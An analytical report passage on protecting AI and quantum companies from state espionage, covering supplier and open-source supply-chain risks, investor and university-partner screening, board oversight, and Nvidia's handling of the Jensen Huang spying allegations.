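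The main American reference is Special Publication 800-161, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies and last revised thoroughly in 2022. Private companies can follow it voluntarily. Its most useful addition to the steps above is to divide the work among three levels of an organisation. Executives decide how much supplier risk to accept. Managers turn that decision into rules for each project, such as keeping labelling firms away from data for an unreleased model. Engineers apply those rules to each system. Without a division like this, the people with the power to reject a supplier may never read the answers to the purchasing department's questionnaires.

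NIST's guidance also provides a catalogue of security controls, identifies which ones suppliers should pass on to their subcontractors, and lists foreign ownership, control or influence among the factors agencies should assess. It runs to more than 300 pages. A frontier AI company could implement most of it, but a start-up would do better to adopt only the ranking of critical suppliers.

NIST treats hostile states as one danger among many, alongside counterfeit parts and bad workmanship, while the US NCSC concentrates on them. ODNI's *Resources* includes its April 2024 guide to the risks of "foreign adversarial exposure" in critical supply chains and separate October 2024 due-diligence guidance for technology companies and their investors. A company needs both approaches because a supplier can pass every technical test in NIST's catalogue and still have owners linked to a hostile state.

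### What a software bill of materials shows and misses

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program. American guidance from 2021 set the minimum contents: each component's supplier, name, version, identifier and dependencies on other components, along with who compiled the list and when.

A bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software, is most useful after someone discovers a flaw. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe one in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a huge number of programs. A company with up-to-date bills of materials could search them for Log4j in minutes, while many others spent weeks finding out where they used it.

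A list of a program's components is much less useful against a deliberate attack that nobody has discovered yet. NPSA's *Secure Innovation for investors* describes how Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service compromised SolarWinds, a software company with customers around the world. The company's Orion software was altered so that an attacker could send administrator-level commands to any affected installation. SolarWinds distributed the altered program as its own, so a list of its components would have looked normal.

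A bill of materials leaves out the people who maintain each component, and it usually covers only the software a company installs. It mostly omits cloud services, hardware, training data and contractors, which are some of the most dangerous parts of an AI company's supply chain.

### An AI laboratory's suppliers

| Supplier | What it can reach | How a state might use it | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
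| Cloud host | Weights while a model runs | Hack or recruit an administrator | Encryption that the host's staff can't undo |
| Data-centre builders and engineers | Rooms, cables, cooling and power systems | Plant a device | Escorts, inspections, a separate network for building systems |
| Open-source code | Whatever the program that uses it can reach | Slip malware into an update | Fixed versions and a wait before updating |
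| Data-labelling firm | Training examples | Copy the data, or infer what the next model will do | Splitting the work and hiding its purpose |
| Contractor | Whatever their account can reach | Steal the login or recruit the person | Short-lived accounts on company laptops |

A cloud host belongs at the top of the ranking, and its risks are the hardest for a laboratory to reduce. Only a few companies can provide the computers that a frontier model needs, so a laboratory can't easily switch hosts if it finds the security inadequate. It can't easily inspect a host's security either. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read American officials' email, and the officials' own precautions didn't stop them. Confidential computing reduces a laboratory's dependence on its host's security, as far as current chips allow.

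The companies that build and maintain data centres get less attention than they should. Cooling and power systems often have remote connections so that the manufacturer can repair them, and an intruder who gets into one of these systems may reach other machines if the operator has not separated the networks. A laboratory that rents space should ask the landlord for the names of the maintenance firms, because it has no contract with them and may not know they exist.

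Volunteers maintain many of the open-source components that AI companies use, so there is often nobody to sign a contract or answer a questionnaire. A company can choose an exact version of each component, check that the file it receives is the one it chose, and wait some days before accepting an update, because someone has often noticed any malware by then. Some updates repair flaws that attackers already use, so urgent repairs need a faster route, with a person reviewing the change.

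Data-labelling firms see what an AI laboratory wants its next model to learn. Someone who saw a thousand new tasks about designing proteins could infer a good deal about the laboratory's plans without seeing the model. These firms also employ many temporary workers, which makes secrecy difficult. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept thousands of pages of clients' project documents in online files that anyone with the link could open.

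Companies often check contractors less carefully than employees because another firm hired the contractors. The group that reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 used a contractor's access. A laboratory can require the contracting firm to run the same checks it runs on its own employees, but limiting each contractor's account to what the current job requires is more reliable.

### Two compromises in the spring of 2026

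The theft from Mercor, the training-data supplier, began in March 2026, when attackers tampered with Trivy, a free program that scans software for flaws. The makers of LiteLLM, a free library that lets programs use many companies' AI models, ran Trivy whenever they prepared a new version. They believe the attackers used the tampered Trivy to steal the password-like token needed to publish LiteLLM. On 24 March the attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and cloud keys from any computer that installed them. The versions were available for only a few hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

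An extortion group then offered Mercor's data for sale, which it said included source code, a database and recorded interviews with contractors. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated what the thieves had learned about its training data, and said the incident did not affect its users' data. Several contractors sued Mercor. Investigators have mostly described the hackers as criminals after money, and nobody has publicly tied the theft to a state, though a state could presumably have bought the data.

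For Meta, Mercor was a direct supplier, LiteLLM was a supplier's supplier, and Trivy was one step further away. A questionnaire to Mercor would probably not have mentioned Trivy. Meta could have reduced its loss without knowing about Trivy, by giving Mercor less information or making it delete finished work.

A state does seem to have been behind the other attack, which Google's threat researchers attributed to a North Korean group that usually steals cryptocurrency. On 31 March the attackers took over the account of a programmer who maintains Axios, a library that programs use to exchange data with websites, and published two versions containing malware. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded one of them. That process had access to the certificate that proves to a Mac that an app comes from OpenAI, so anyone who stole the certificate could have passed off malware as ChatGPT.

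OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had accessed user data or its intellectual property, and concluded that they had probably not taken the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and made Mac users update their apps. The company blamed its own settings, which did not fix the exact version of a component or impose a waiting period on new releases. Either precaution would have taken little effort. The attack spread to anyone who downloaded the library, and there is no public evidence that the North Koreans were targeting OpenAI in particular.

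### What investors and partners can get out

City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* reported in 2023 that MI5 had seen more than 20 Chinese firms consider or attempt investments to gain access to sensitive British technology. Koopman (2026), in *'Expect to be spied on'*, reported that by October 2026 the head of MI5 was telling British technology start-ups to expect foreign spies to target them.

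A July 2024 US NCSC bulletin warned that foreign investors may ask for secret data under the guise of "due diligence before investing", according to ITPro's *'Foreign threat actors' are targeting US tech startups to steal IP*. They may also route money through intermediaries in several countries, or take minority stakes that attract less official scrutiny. The US NCSC issued a related bulletin on Western start-ups in September 2025 and another on "non-traditional collectors" in April 2026.

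The British guidance suggests looking at five things about an investor:

- its reputation and track record
- where its money comes from, since a hostile investor may hide its involvement
- the laws that it has to obey
- any unexpected commercial, political or military ties
- whether another country has put it on a restricted list.

The source of the money is usually the most revealing of these and the hardest to establish. Restricted lists are easy to check, but they lag behind events and can change. The US Defense Department added IDG Capital, a Chinese firm that had invested in more than 1,600 companies, to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2024 and removed it that December. A start-up that took IDG's money in 2023 would have passed a check against the list that year, failed it for most of 2024 and passed it again after the removal.

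Partners need the same scrutiny. Smiths (Harlow), a British precision-engineering company, agreed an £8 million deal with China's Future Aerospace in 2017. After receiving the first £3 million, Smiths shared sensitive details and promised to train the Chinese company's engineers. Future Aerospace later withdrew, citing trouble getting approvals in China, and did not pay the rest. Smiths went into administration in 2020 and blamed the alleged theft of its designs and the broken deal. According to press reports, it had also lost a licence to make military equipment because of its Chinese links. A failing company has reasons to blame someone else, but the order of events is still a good argument for releasing technical details in step with payment and withholding the most valuable ones.

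NPSA's other British example is weaker. Thieves took laptops from a Scottish renewable-energy manufacturer in 2011, two months after a 60-person delegation led by a senior Chinese official visited it. Pictures of a nearly identical Chinese wave-power machine appeared a few years later. The timing is suspicious, but nobody has shown who took the laptops.

Customers can extract knowledge too, usually by asking for detailed specifications or an early trial. A company that sells AI chips or computing time also faces risks from where its product ends up, which is why American officials have looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia's chips.

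### Government screening of investments

Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires investors to get government clearance before certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI and quantum technology. This applies to British investors too. Clearance is generally required when an investor's share of the company or its votes passes 25%, and a deal completed without required clearance is legally void. Ministers can also examine smaller deals that give an investor real influence, and companies can notify the government voluntarily. The government clears the great majority of notified deals within 30 working days.

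In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national-security risks. Since 2018 its powers have extended to some small stakes in companies with sensitive technology. A stake of any size can fall under review if it gives a foreign investor a board seat, an observer's seat, non-public technical information or a say in how the company uses its technology. Export-control lists partly determine which technologies count, so the September 2024 controls on quantum computers also widened the committee's jurisdiction. Foreigners who invest in a fund run by Americans, without such access or influence, mostly fall outside it.

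Both systems are better at catching large or openly foreign purchases than small ones with hidden owners. Officials can't call in a deal that nobody has reported, and a start-up can't tell the government who its investor is if it doesn't know. Screening therefore depends on the company first doing some checks on its investors.

### A fund with hidden owners

Suppose a British start-up with 30 staff makes superconducting quantum chips and needs £4 million. A fund with an office in London offers the whole sum in exchange for 12% of the shares, an observer's seat on the board and access to the fabrication records before signing.

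The London firm manages the fund but supplies almost none of its money. In this example, 60% of the money comes from a British Virgin Islands company owned by a Singapore company. A Chinese provincial government's investment arm owns 45% of the Singapore company, and two businesspeople own the rest. The provincial government therefore indirectly holds 27% of the fund (60% × 45%) and about 3% of the start-up, which seems harmless.

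But the founders can't determine who has control by multiplying the stakes, which only shows how the profits would be divided. If the investment arm appoints the Singapore company's directors, it controls the full 60%, and a London manager who hopes to raise another fund has a strong reason to please it. A board observer receives the same papers whether the stake behind the seat is 3% or 30%.

At first the founders see only the London firm. They ask it to name everyone who supplies more than 10% of the fund's money, and to trace each one to a person, a government or a listed company. The manager names the company in the British Virgin Islands but refuses to go further, citing promises of confidentiality. The founders therefore can't say where most of the money comes from, but the refusal is not evidence of spying, because many legitimate funds would give the same answer.

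The founders can still negotiate. NPSA and the UK NCSC warn in an older booklet that early talks can reveal sensitive details, especially if a company hasn't decided beforehand what it will share. The founders could show test results from finished chips but withhold the fabrication records. An independent physicist could inspect those records and tell the fund only whether the company's claims are true. The founders could also refuse the observer's seat and reserve the right to buy back the shares if the fund's backers change. An investor who mainly wants a return can accept most of these terms. If the fund still insists on seeing the fabrication records, the founders should end the talks.

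At 12%, the deal falls below the British threshold for compulsory notification. The founders can notify the government voluntarily, and probably should, since officials may know who is behind the Singapore company. They should send the names they have and the manager's refusal.

Turning down the money may cost less than it seems. Suppose an investor with known owners offers the same £4 million but values the company 10% lower, and so wants 13.3% of the shares. The existing owners would keep 86.7% instead of 88%. If losing the recipes would halve the company's value, the safer offer is better once the chance that the fund leaks them exceeds about 3%. This comparison no longer applies if there is no other offer and the company has two months of cash left. Founders in that position will be tempted to stop asking questions, and a hostile investor may well seek out such founders.

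### University partners and the MI5 alert

On 30 September 2026 MI5 issued an espionage alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. It said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) and that its main purpose was to "fund academic research that directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) called the alert unprecedented. Associated Press' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reported that more than 100 academics linked to Britain had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the institute. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told academics to end all arrangements with the institute.

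The projects covered AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding data inside pictures). *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), China Money Network's repost of an article from The Guardian, reported that some of the academics also received Chinese honours. MI5 said many people had dealt with the institute in good faith because it had obscured its links to the ministry. Anyone who continues to deal with it now could face prosecution under the National Security Act 2023.

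China called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*). MI5 has published its conclusions but not the intelligence behind them, so outsiders can't check the link to the ministry. However, MI5 rarely names an organisation in this way and would be embarrassed if it were wrong. The figure of 100 academics counts people who worked on funded projects, many of whom may have handed over nothing they wouldn't have published anyway.

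A research funder gets more than the published paper. It chooses the questions, sees results early and can talk to the researchers about what failed, and so acquires some of their tacit knowledge. The US NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025) says that foreign intelligence services and their proxies continue to exploit the openness of universities.

A professor who advises an AI or quantum start-up two days a week may run a laboratory that someone else pays for. The company should therefore ask its academic partners every year to list all their funders. It should also agree with them in writing which results belong to the joint project and who may see those results before publication.

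A list of funders would not have been enough in this case, because the institute's name looked harmless. The subject matter may have been a better warning sign. A civilian body that pays foreign academics to study covert communications should be able to explain why it wants the work. British universities can also take such questions to a government advice team, which has access to information that professors can't find online.

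### Do the checks predict breaches?

Outside firms are involved in a large share of breaches. Verizon analysed more than 12,000 breaches for its 2025 report and found a third party involved in 30% of them, double the previous year's share. SecurityScorecard, which sells ratings of companies' security, put the figure at about 36% for breaches in 2024.

Verizon's figure includes cases in which attackers exploited a flaw in software the victim had bought, even if nobody had broken into the supplier. Most breaches in such reports are committed for money, and quiet theft by a state is less likely to appear in them. Both figures justify some spending on checking suppliers, but they don't show that the checks would have prevented the breaches.

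Customers usually check suppliers with a questionnaire. In a 2020 survey of 154 specialists in supplier risk, 84% said they used questionnaires, but only 14% were highly confident that suppliers did what their answers claimed. The survey's sponsor, RiskRecon, sells ratings that compete with questionnaires, but the result is believable because a supplier fills in the form to win a contract and seldom has to prove its answers. A questionnaire's main value is probably legal, since a false answer gives the customer grounds to end the contract.

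Security ratings rely on what an outsider can measure, such as unpatched servers and badly configured email, and these measurements can help predict security incidents. In 2015 Yang Liu and colleagues trained a program on 258 such measurements and compared its predictions with more than 1,000 reported incidents. It identified about 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

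However, ratings have the same problem as insider detectors. If six of a company's 300 suppliers will have a serious breach this year, a tool that accurate would flag about five of them, along with 29 that will be fine. The flags are useful for deciding which suppliers to call first, but they are a poor reason to drop one. An outside scan also can't detect a bribed administrator or a hidden owner, which matter most when the attacker is a state.

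The figures for certificates are somewhat better. Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for five basic controls, including prompt updates and limited administrator rights. The UK government's *ministerial letter on cyber security* asks the leaders of the largest businesses to require it throughout their supply chains, and says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. But careful companies are more likely to get certified, so certification can't account for all of the difference. Insurance claims also mostly concern ransomware and fraud rather than state-sponsored theft, and these controls would do little to stop China's Ministry of State Security.

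There is hardly any evidence of this kind for investors and research partners. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether companies that trace their investors' owners lose less know-how. The case for tracing owners rests on examples such as Smiths (Harlow) and on the very low cost of some checks.

### What a small firm can afford

Most small firms do little supply-chain due diligence. In the British government's 2025 survey, only 14% of businesses said they reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 7% said they reviewed those from their wider supply chain.

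A full due-diligence programme would be too much for a small start-up. If a 30-person company has 60 suppliers and spends ten hours checking each one, the work takes 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working year, and that person is probably an engineer. If only six of the suppliers can reach anything valuable, checking those six takes 60 hours and is likely to provide most of the benefit. Basic Cyber Essentials certification costs a small firm a few hundred pounds, plus the work of meeting the standard.

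Checking investors takes less time because there are fewer of them, and it can pay for itself. Rob Dartnall, who runs the threat-intelligence firm SecAlliance, told ITPro that clients ask SecAlliance to assess companies that have taken money from foreign funds, particularly Chinese ones, and that those companies are often excluded from tenders. A start-up that hopes to sell to a government or a defence company therefore has a reason to ask who owns an investor, even if its founders think the risk of spying is small.

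One objection to supplier checks is that they harm small suppliers. A five-person company that makes lasers for quantum computers may receive a different questionnaire from each customer, each with hundreds of questions. Some small suppliers will give up and leave the business to larger competitors. Buyers would then depend on fewer suppliers, each a more attractive target. Quantum companies already buy refrigerators from a handful of makers, so they can tolerate little further loss of suppliers.

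Large customers could avoid much of the damage by accepting a common certificate instead of their own forms and by paying for any extra security they need. An AI company that spends billions on computing can afford to send its own engineers to help a small supplier if a breach there would expose the company's research. The company would probably learn more from a day on site than from the supplier's written answers.

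## Board engagement and executives as targets

Staff vetting, isolated networks and supplier checks cost money and slow a company down, and a security chief rarely has the authority to decide how much of each is worth having. That decision belongs to executives and directors. Executives manage the company, which includes hiring people, signing contracts and running the security programme. Directors oversee the executives, appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest spending and answer to shareholders.

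Board engagement means that directors decide how much espionage risk to accept, fund the defence, receive reports on it and test those reports. Directors who only sit through a yearly presentation on Chinese hackers are aware of the risk but not engaged. An outsider with access to the minutes could tell the difference by looking for a decision that cost the company money or delayed its work.

### What an engaged board does

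An engaged board names the few assets whose theft would hurt the company most. The security team will have a much longer list, but directors can't usefully discuss 200 assets. A frontier AI company's board might choose the weights of unreleased models and a handful of research findings, and a quantum start-up's board might choose its fabrication records.

The board then chooses which attacker to defend each asset against. RAND's security levels help here because they describe attackers by their people, time and money. A board could decide, for example, that unreleased weights should be safe from a leading intelligence service's ordinary operations within two years. Directors should make this choice themselves because it trades security against revenue and research speed, and executives whose pay depends on growth tend to prefer the lower level.

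The budget has to match the chosen security level, or the company won't be able to reach it. Suppose the security chief asks for $40 million to reach that level and the board approves $25 million. The directors should ask what the smaller sum leaves exposed and either accept that risk in writing or lower the target.

Directors also need to hear from the security chief without the chief executive in the room, at least a few times a year. Bad news that reaches them only through the chief executive may be late or softened. Warnings to the board like Leopold Aschenbrenner's would cause less trouble if directors regularly asked for them, whoever is right about his dispute with OpenAI. It also helps if the chief executive can't dismiss the security chief without the board's consent.

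A company can test all of this in a rehearsal, which might begin on a Friday evening with a call from the FBI saying that part of the company's newest model is on a server abroad. Participants have two hours to decide whether to cut off outgoing connections, what to tell customers and investors, and which staff can be told while an insider may still be responsible. The exercise will probably reveal mundane but serious gaps, such as a shutdown that only one engineer knows how to perform. In at least one version, the suspect should be a senior executive.

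### What the law asks of directors

| | Who has to comply | What it asks for | If the board falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware case law | Directors and officers of Delaware companies | A good-faith effort to get reports on central risks and respond to warnings | Shareholders can sue, but must show bad faith |
| US securities rules of 2023 | Companies listed in the United States | Prompt reports of material cyber incidents, and a yearly account of board oversight | Regulators can seek penalties, and investors can sue over misleading statements |
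| Britain's Cyber Governance Code | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Quarterly reports, a yearly rehearsal and a named owner for each risk | No penalty |

Delaware's courts matter most because many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in the state. Under the *Caremark* ruling of 1996 and later cases, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings central risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and received no regular reports about it.

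Shareholders tried a similar argument against the directors of SolarWinds after Russian intelligence compromised its software. They said the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. A judge dismissed the case in 2022 because the board had assigned the subject to committees, and even if those committees did the job badly, poor oversight is not bad faith. He also doubted that failing to stop an outside criminal is comparable to letting the company break the law. In January 2023, the same court held in a case about McDonald's that executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

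A board therefore needs to do very little about espionage to be safe from a Delaware lawsuit. California's 2025 frontier AI law may raise the legal risk somewhat, because a board that ignored signs that the company was breaking its own published framework would be overlooking unlawful conduct, not just a business risk.

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, adopted rules that require a listed company to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security. In August 2025 F5, a maker of network equipment, discovered that hackers working for a state had been inside its systems for a long time and had taken some of its source code. The Justice Department allowed a delay, and F5 announced the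 theft in October.

These rules cover incidents on a company's information systems. They would mostly not cover a recorder hidden behind a television, or a researcher who carries an algorithmic insight in their head to a rival. The SEC also proposed requiring companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, but it dropped this requirement from the final rules.

Britain's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, published in April 2025, comes closest to describing an engaged board. Under the code, directors should know which information and services are critical, set how much risk to accept, talk regularly with the security chief, get formal reports at least quarterly, and make sure the company rehearses its incident plan at least once a year. But the code is about cyber risk, so a board could follow all of it without discussing employees recruited by a foreign state. In the government's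 2025 survey, 27% of businesses had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, down from 38% in 2021.

### Arrangements at AI companies

OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024 that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. He left that September, when the committee became an independent body of directors led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with the power to delay model releases. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The arrangement looks strong on paper because the committee has both expertise and a power that executives can't ignore. But it also oversees the safety of every new model, and OpenAI has not said how much time the committee spends on countering espionage.

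In 2025 Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, to its national security advisory council, Ma reports. Such advisers can explain how intelligence services choose their targets and can probably get a response from officials. But they can't set a budget or dismiss a chief executive, so they can't replace directors who ask about the same threats.

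Anthropic's stock-market filing warns about state pressure on staff and job applicants with false identities. The filing is better evidence than a company blog post because investors can sue over misleading statements. But lawyers also have a reason to list every danger they can think of, and a warning to investors doesn't show that the directors have acted on it.

### Why executives neglect espionage

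Tom Lyons, the former CIA officer, told senators in April 2026 that the executives who should care most about espionage typically don't. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A theft usually harms the company only years later.
2. Executives concentrate on quarterly earnings and near-term revenue.
3. A company that discloses a theft suffers for it.
4. Accounting rules keep the loss out of its financial statements.
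5. So executives see counterintelligence as a cost and spend too little on it.

Lyons supports the first step with the example of Nortel, once the most valuable technology company in North America. Hackers linked to the Chinese military stayed in its systems for nearly ten years, while its Chinese competitor Huawei grew into a world leader. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009. It had also been through the dot-com crash and an accounting scandal, so nobody can say how much of its decline was due to the hackers.

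Another of his examples contradicts the first step, since harm can evidently come very quickly when the thief is also a customer. In 2011 the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel recruited an employee of American Superconductor (AMSC) to hand over AMSC's control software. Sinovel, which was AMSC's largest customer and provided more than 70% of its revenue, abruptly stopped accepting shipments. AMSC lost over a billion dollars in market value and went from more than 900 employees to fewer than 300.

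AI probably falls in between. A thief with enough chips could run stolen weights within days, and the advantage might last only months. But the victim would see only that a competitor had improved, which could also result from good research.

An executive with a short horizon can have good reason to neglect security even when doing so is bad for the company. Suppose a theft this year would cost the company $200 million six years from now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that loss is about $113 million today. A programme that lowers the chance of theft from 10% to 5% is therefore worth about $5.6 million to long-term shareholders, who would gain from it at a price of $3 million. A chief executive whose bonus depends on the next three years' profits would bear the expense but see no benefit, because the loss would come later. This applies less to founders who own a large part of the company,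 and founders run several of the leading AI companies.

There is decent evidence that disclosing a theft hurts a company's share price. F5's shares fell by about 12% the day after its announcement, which was an unusually large drop. In a 2021 study of cyberattacks on American companies, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that shares fell by around 1% on average when attackers took customers' financial data, with no clear drop after other attacks. In a 2001 study of early prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, Chris Carr and Larry Gorman found that victims' shares tended to fall when the thefts became public, but they had only a few cases.

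Lyons adds that Beijing may retaliate by shutting a company out of the Chinese market. This must be a serious concern for a manufacturer with Chinese customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they have much less to lose.

In the accounting step of his argument, Lyons is right about the result but partly wrong about the cause. He blames ASC 450-20, the American standard on uncertain losses, which he says requires companies to disclose only losses that are probable and estimable. That is actually the test for recording a loss in the accounts. A company generally still has to describe a reasonably possible loss in a note, even if it can't estimate the amount.

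A more basic reason is that American accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense in the year it happens. A secret training method never appears on the balance sheet, so the company has nothing to write down when someone steals it. The accounts don't record the sales it loses as a result either.

Such losses can be estimated. Lyons himself gives a figure of up to $8.75 billion for the memory-chip secrets taken from Micron, and the judge who sentenced Sinovel put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. Both figures came out of legal proceedings, which gave someone a reason to calculate them, but a board could ask for a rough estimate without waiting for a prosecution.

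The argument applies well to a mid-sized listed manufacturer that sells to China, but less well to a frontier AI company, which has fewer Chinese sales and has been hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. Lyons has a stake in the conclusion because his organisation helps companies defend themselves, but most of his reasoning doesn't depend on trusting him.

He proposes changing the incentives by giving companies a share of any fines if they report state-sponsored theft in confidence. The government would also subsidise companies' defences through tax credits and would back insurance against such thefts. The share of fines looks weak by his own figures. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC paid $60 million over the Micron theft, so even the whole fine would have covered only 0.7% of the estimated loss. A tax credit seems more promising because it would pay for detection even if no one is convicted,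 though companies would be tempted to relabel ordinary IT spending to claim it.

### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models. Senior executives at companies like this can be targets for foreign intelligence services because they know about unreleased products and can authorise access to sensitive systems. An intelligence service could use an executive's debts or private relationships as leverage. Boards can reduce this risk by giving executives a confidential way to report approaches and threats, and by deciding in advance who will investigate a report about the chief executive.

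The message followed press reports that American officials believed he had been involved with a Chinese spy. The woman was Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and former executive of Megaspeed. *China is outshining the US at the spy game* (Feng, 2026) describes Megaspeed as a data-centre builder that became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia.

Officials reportedly allege that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang (Moon (2026), *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*) and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. Separately, Megaspeed is under criminal investigation over possible export control breaches, and many officials think the suspected diversion of chips to China threatens national security more than the affair does. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with the controls. Guo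 Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the spying allegation "unsubstantiated" and "nothing but smears against China". Reuters could not reach Alice Huang.

American agencies agree on the facts about her but not on what they mean, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026). The agencies have intelligence that she was in contact with people associated with the ministry.

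- A classified memo by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset. The New York Times first reported the memo.
- The FBI's assessment is that the intelligence does not show her to be an officer or an asset of Chinese intelligence.
- The CIA has said that the reporting does not clearly show that she had sensitive national security information or was passing it on, but that new evidence may emerge.
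- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it unclear whether she was an asset.

The CIA's analysis also indicates that she was in touch with the ministry because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with it. If so, the contact alone is weak evidence of spying, since an executive handling large orders of American chips could hardly refuse to answer the ministry's questions. The contact is still a concern, because someone who has to answer those questions may end up passing on what she knows. The public evidence doesn't establish whether she was spying, and the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion in November.

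Nvidia's board moved quickly at first, opening an inquiry on 8 November under a committee of independent directors. The board said it had confidence in Jensen Huang and "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Two days later, Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm.

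Huang resigned on 12 November, according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, but Reuters wrote that the board had ousted him. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over as interim chief executive. The following week, Huang said publicly that he would be honoured to return. Board chair Harvey Jones replied that the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan (2026), *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

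Donald Trump called for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO on Sunday 22 November, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day. Nvidia said that the directors were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior government officials, were confident that he posed no national security risk. Trump said, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He also cited the attorney general's assurance that officials knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law. According to Reuters, the agencies had not formally debated their different readings of the intelligence before Huang lost his job.

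At a closed-door hearing on 1 December, Jensen Huang told House members that he had never given Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information (CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). He also said he did not believe that she was a spy (Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026)). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) is a summary by the committee's Republican majority, who are critical of him, and not a transcript. According to this summary, at least once in China she had unmonitored access to his phone and computer, which held sensitive business information, and he could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on her or on Megaspeed.

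Two days later, at a Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with export controls. He also said that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were about Nvidia's profits and national security, not the affair (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

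### When the exposed insider is the chief executive

A company that has doubts about an engineer can restrict their access and carry on, but this is much harder with a chief executive, who can see almost everything and appoints the people who would normally investigate. Investors may also take the executive's side. Nvidia's shares rose 33% at the opening on the day Huang returned, so investors had valued the company about a quarter lower without him. Part of that rise was probably relief that the uncertainty was over, but few boards would hold out for long against a loss of that size. OpenAI's directors faced similar pressure in 2023, when they dismissed Altman and took him back within days after employees revolted.

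The board could act without knowing whether Alice Huang was a spy, because an undisclosed relationship between a chief executive and an executive of a major customer is a conflict of interest either way. As soon as the directors learned of it, they could remove the chief executive from all decisions about Megaspeed, have outside specialists examine and replace his devices, and review the sales he had been involved in. These measures are far less drastic than dismissal and easy to reverse.

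The independent directors were right to hire their own lawyers, but the board's timing was poor. It declared confidence in Huang on the day it opened the inquiry and reinstated him before the inquiry had finished. Nvidia has promised to complete the investigation, but the investigators may now have to question employees about Huang, who is their boss again. One governance expert told CBS News that rehiring him showed a "lack of courage".

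The McDonald's case shows the risk of deciding early. In 2019 the board dismissed Steve Easterbrook, the chief executive, over a relationship with an employee, and let him keep a large severance package. The next year a tip led to evidence, in his company email, of other relationships. McDonald's sued, and he returned shares and cash worth about $105 million.

Nvidia's directors have a reasonable defence. Nobody had accused Huang of a crime, and shareholders clearly wanted him back. A board can't collect intelligence on its own chief executive, so the government was the obvious place to ask about national security. But the officials who reassured the board belonged to an administration whose president was publicly campaigning for one answer, and the directors could have asked to hear from the FBI and CIA directly. A director with a security clearance could have heard more detail.

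The intelligence agencies had been reporting on Alice Huang's contacts for months, yet the New York Times story caused uproar among directors, which suggests that at least some of them learned about the suspicions from the press. An official who is worried about a chief executive needs someone else at the company to warn. The board can name an independent director for this purpose and tell the FBI who it is, though the FBI may still keep quiet to protect its sources.

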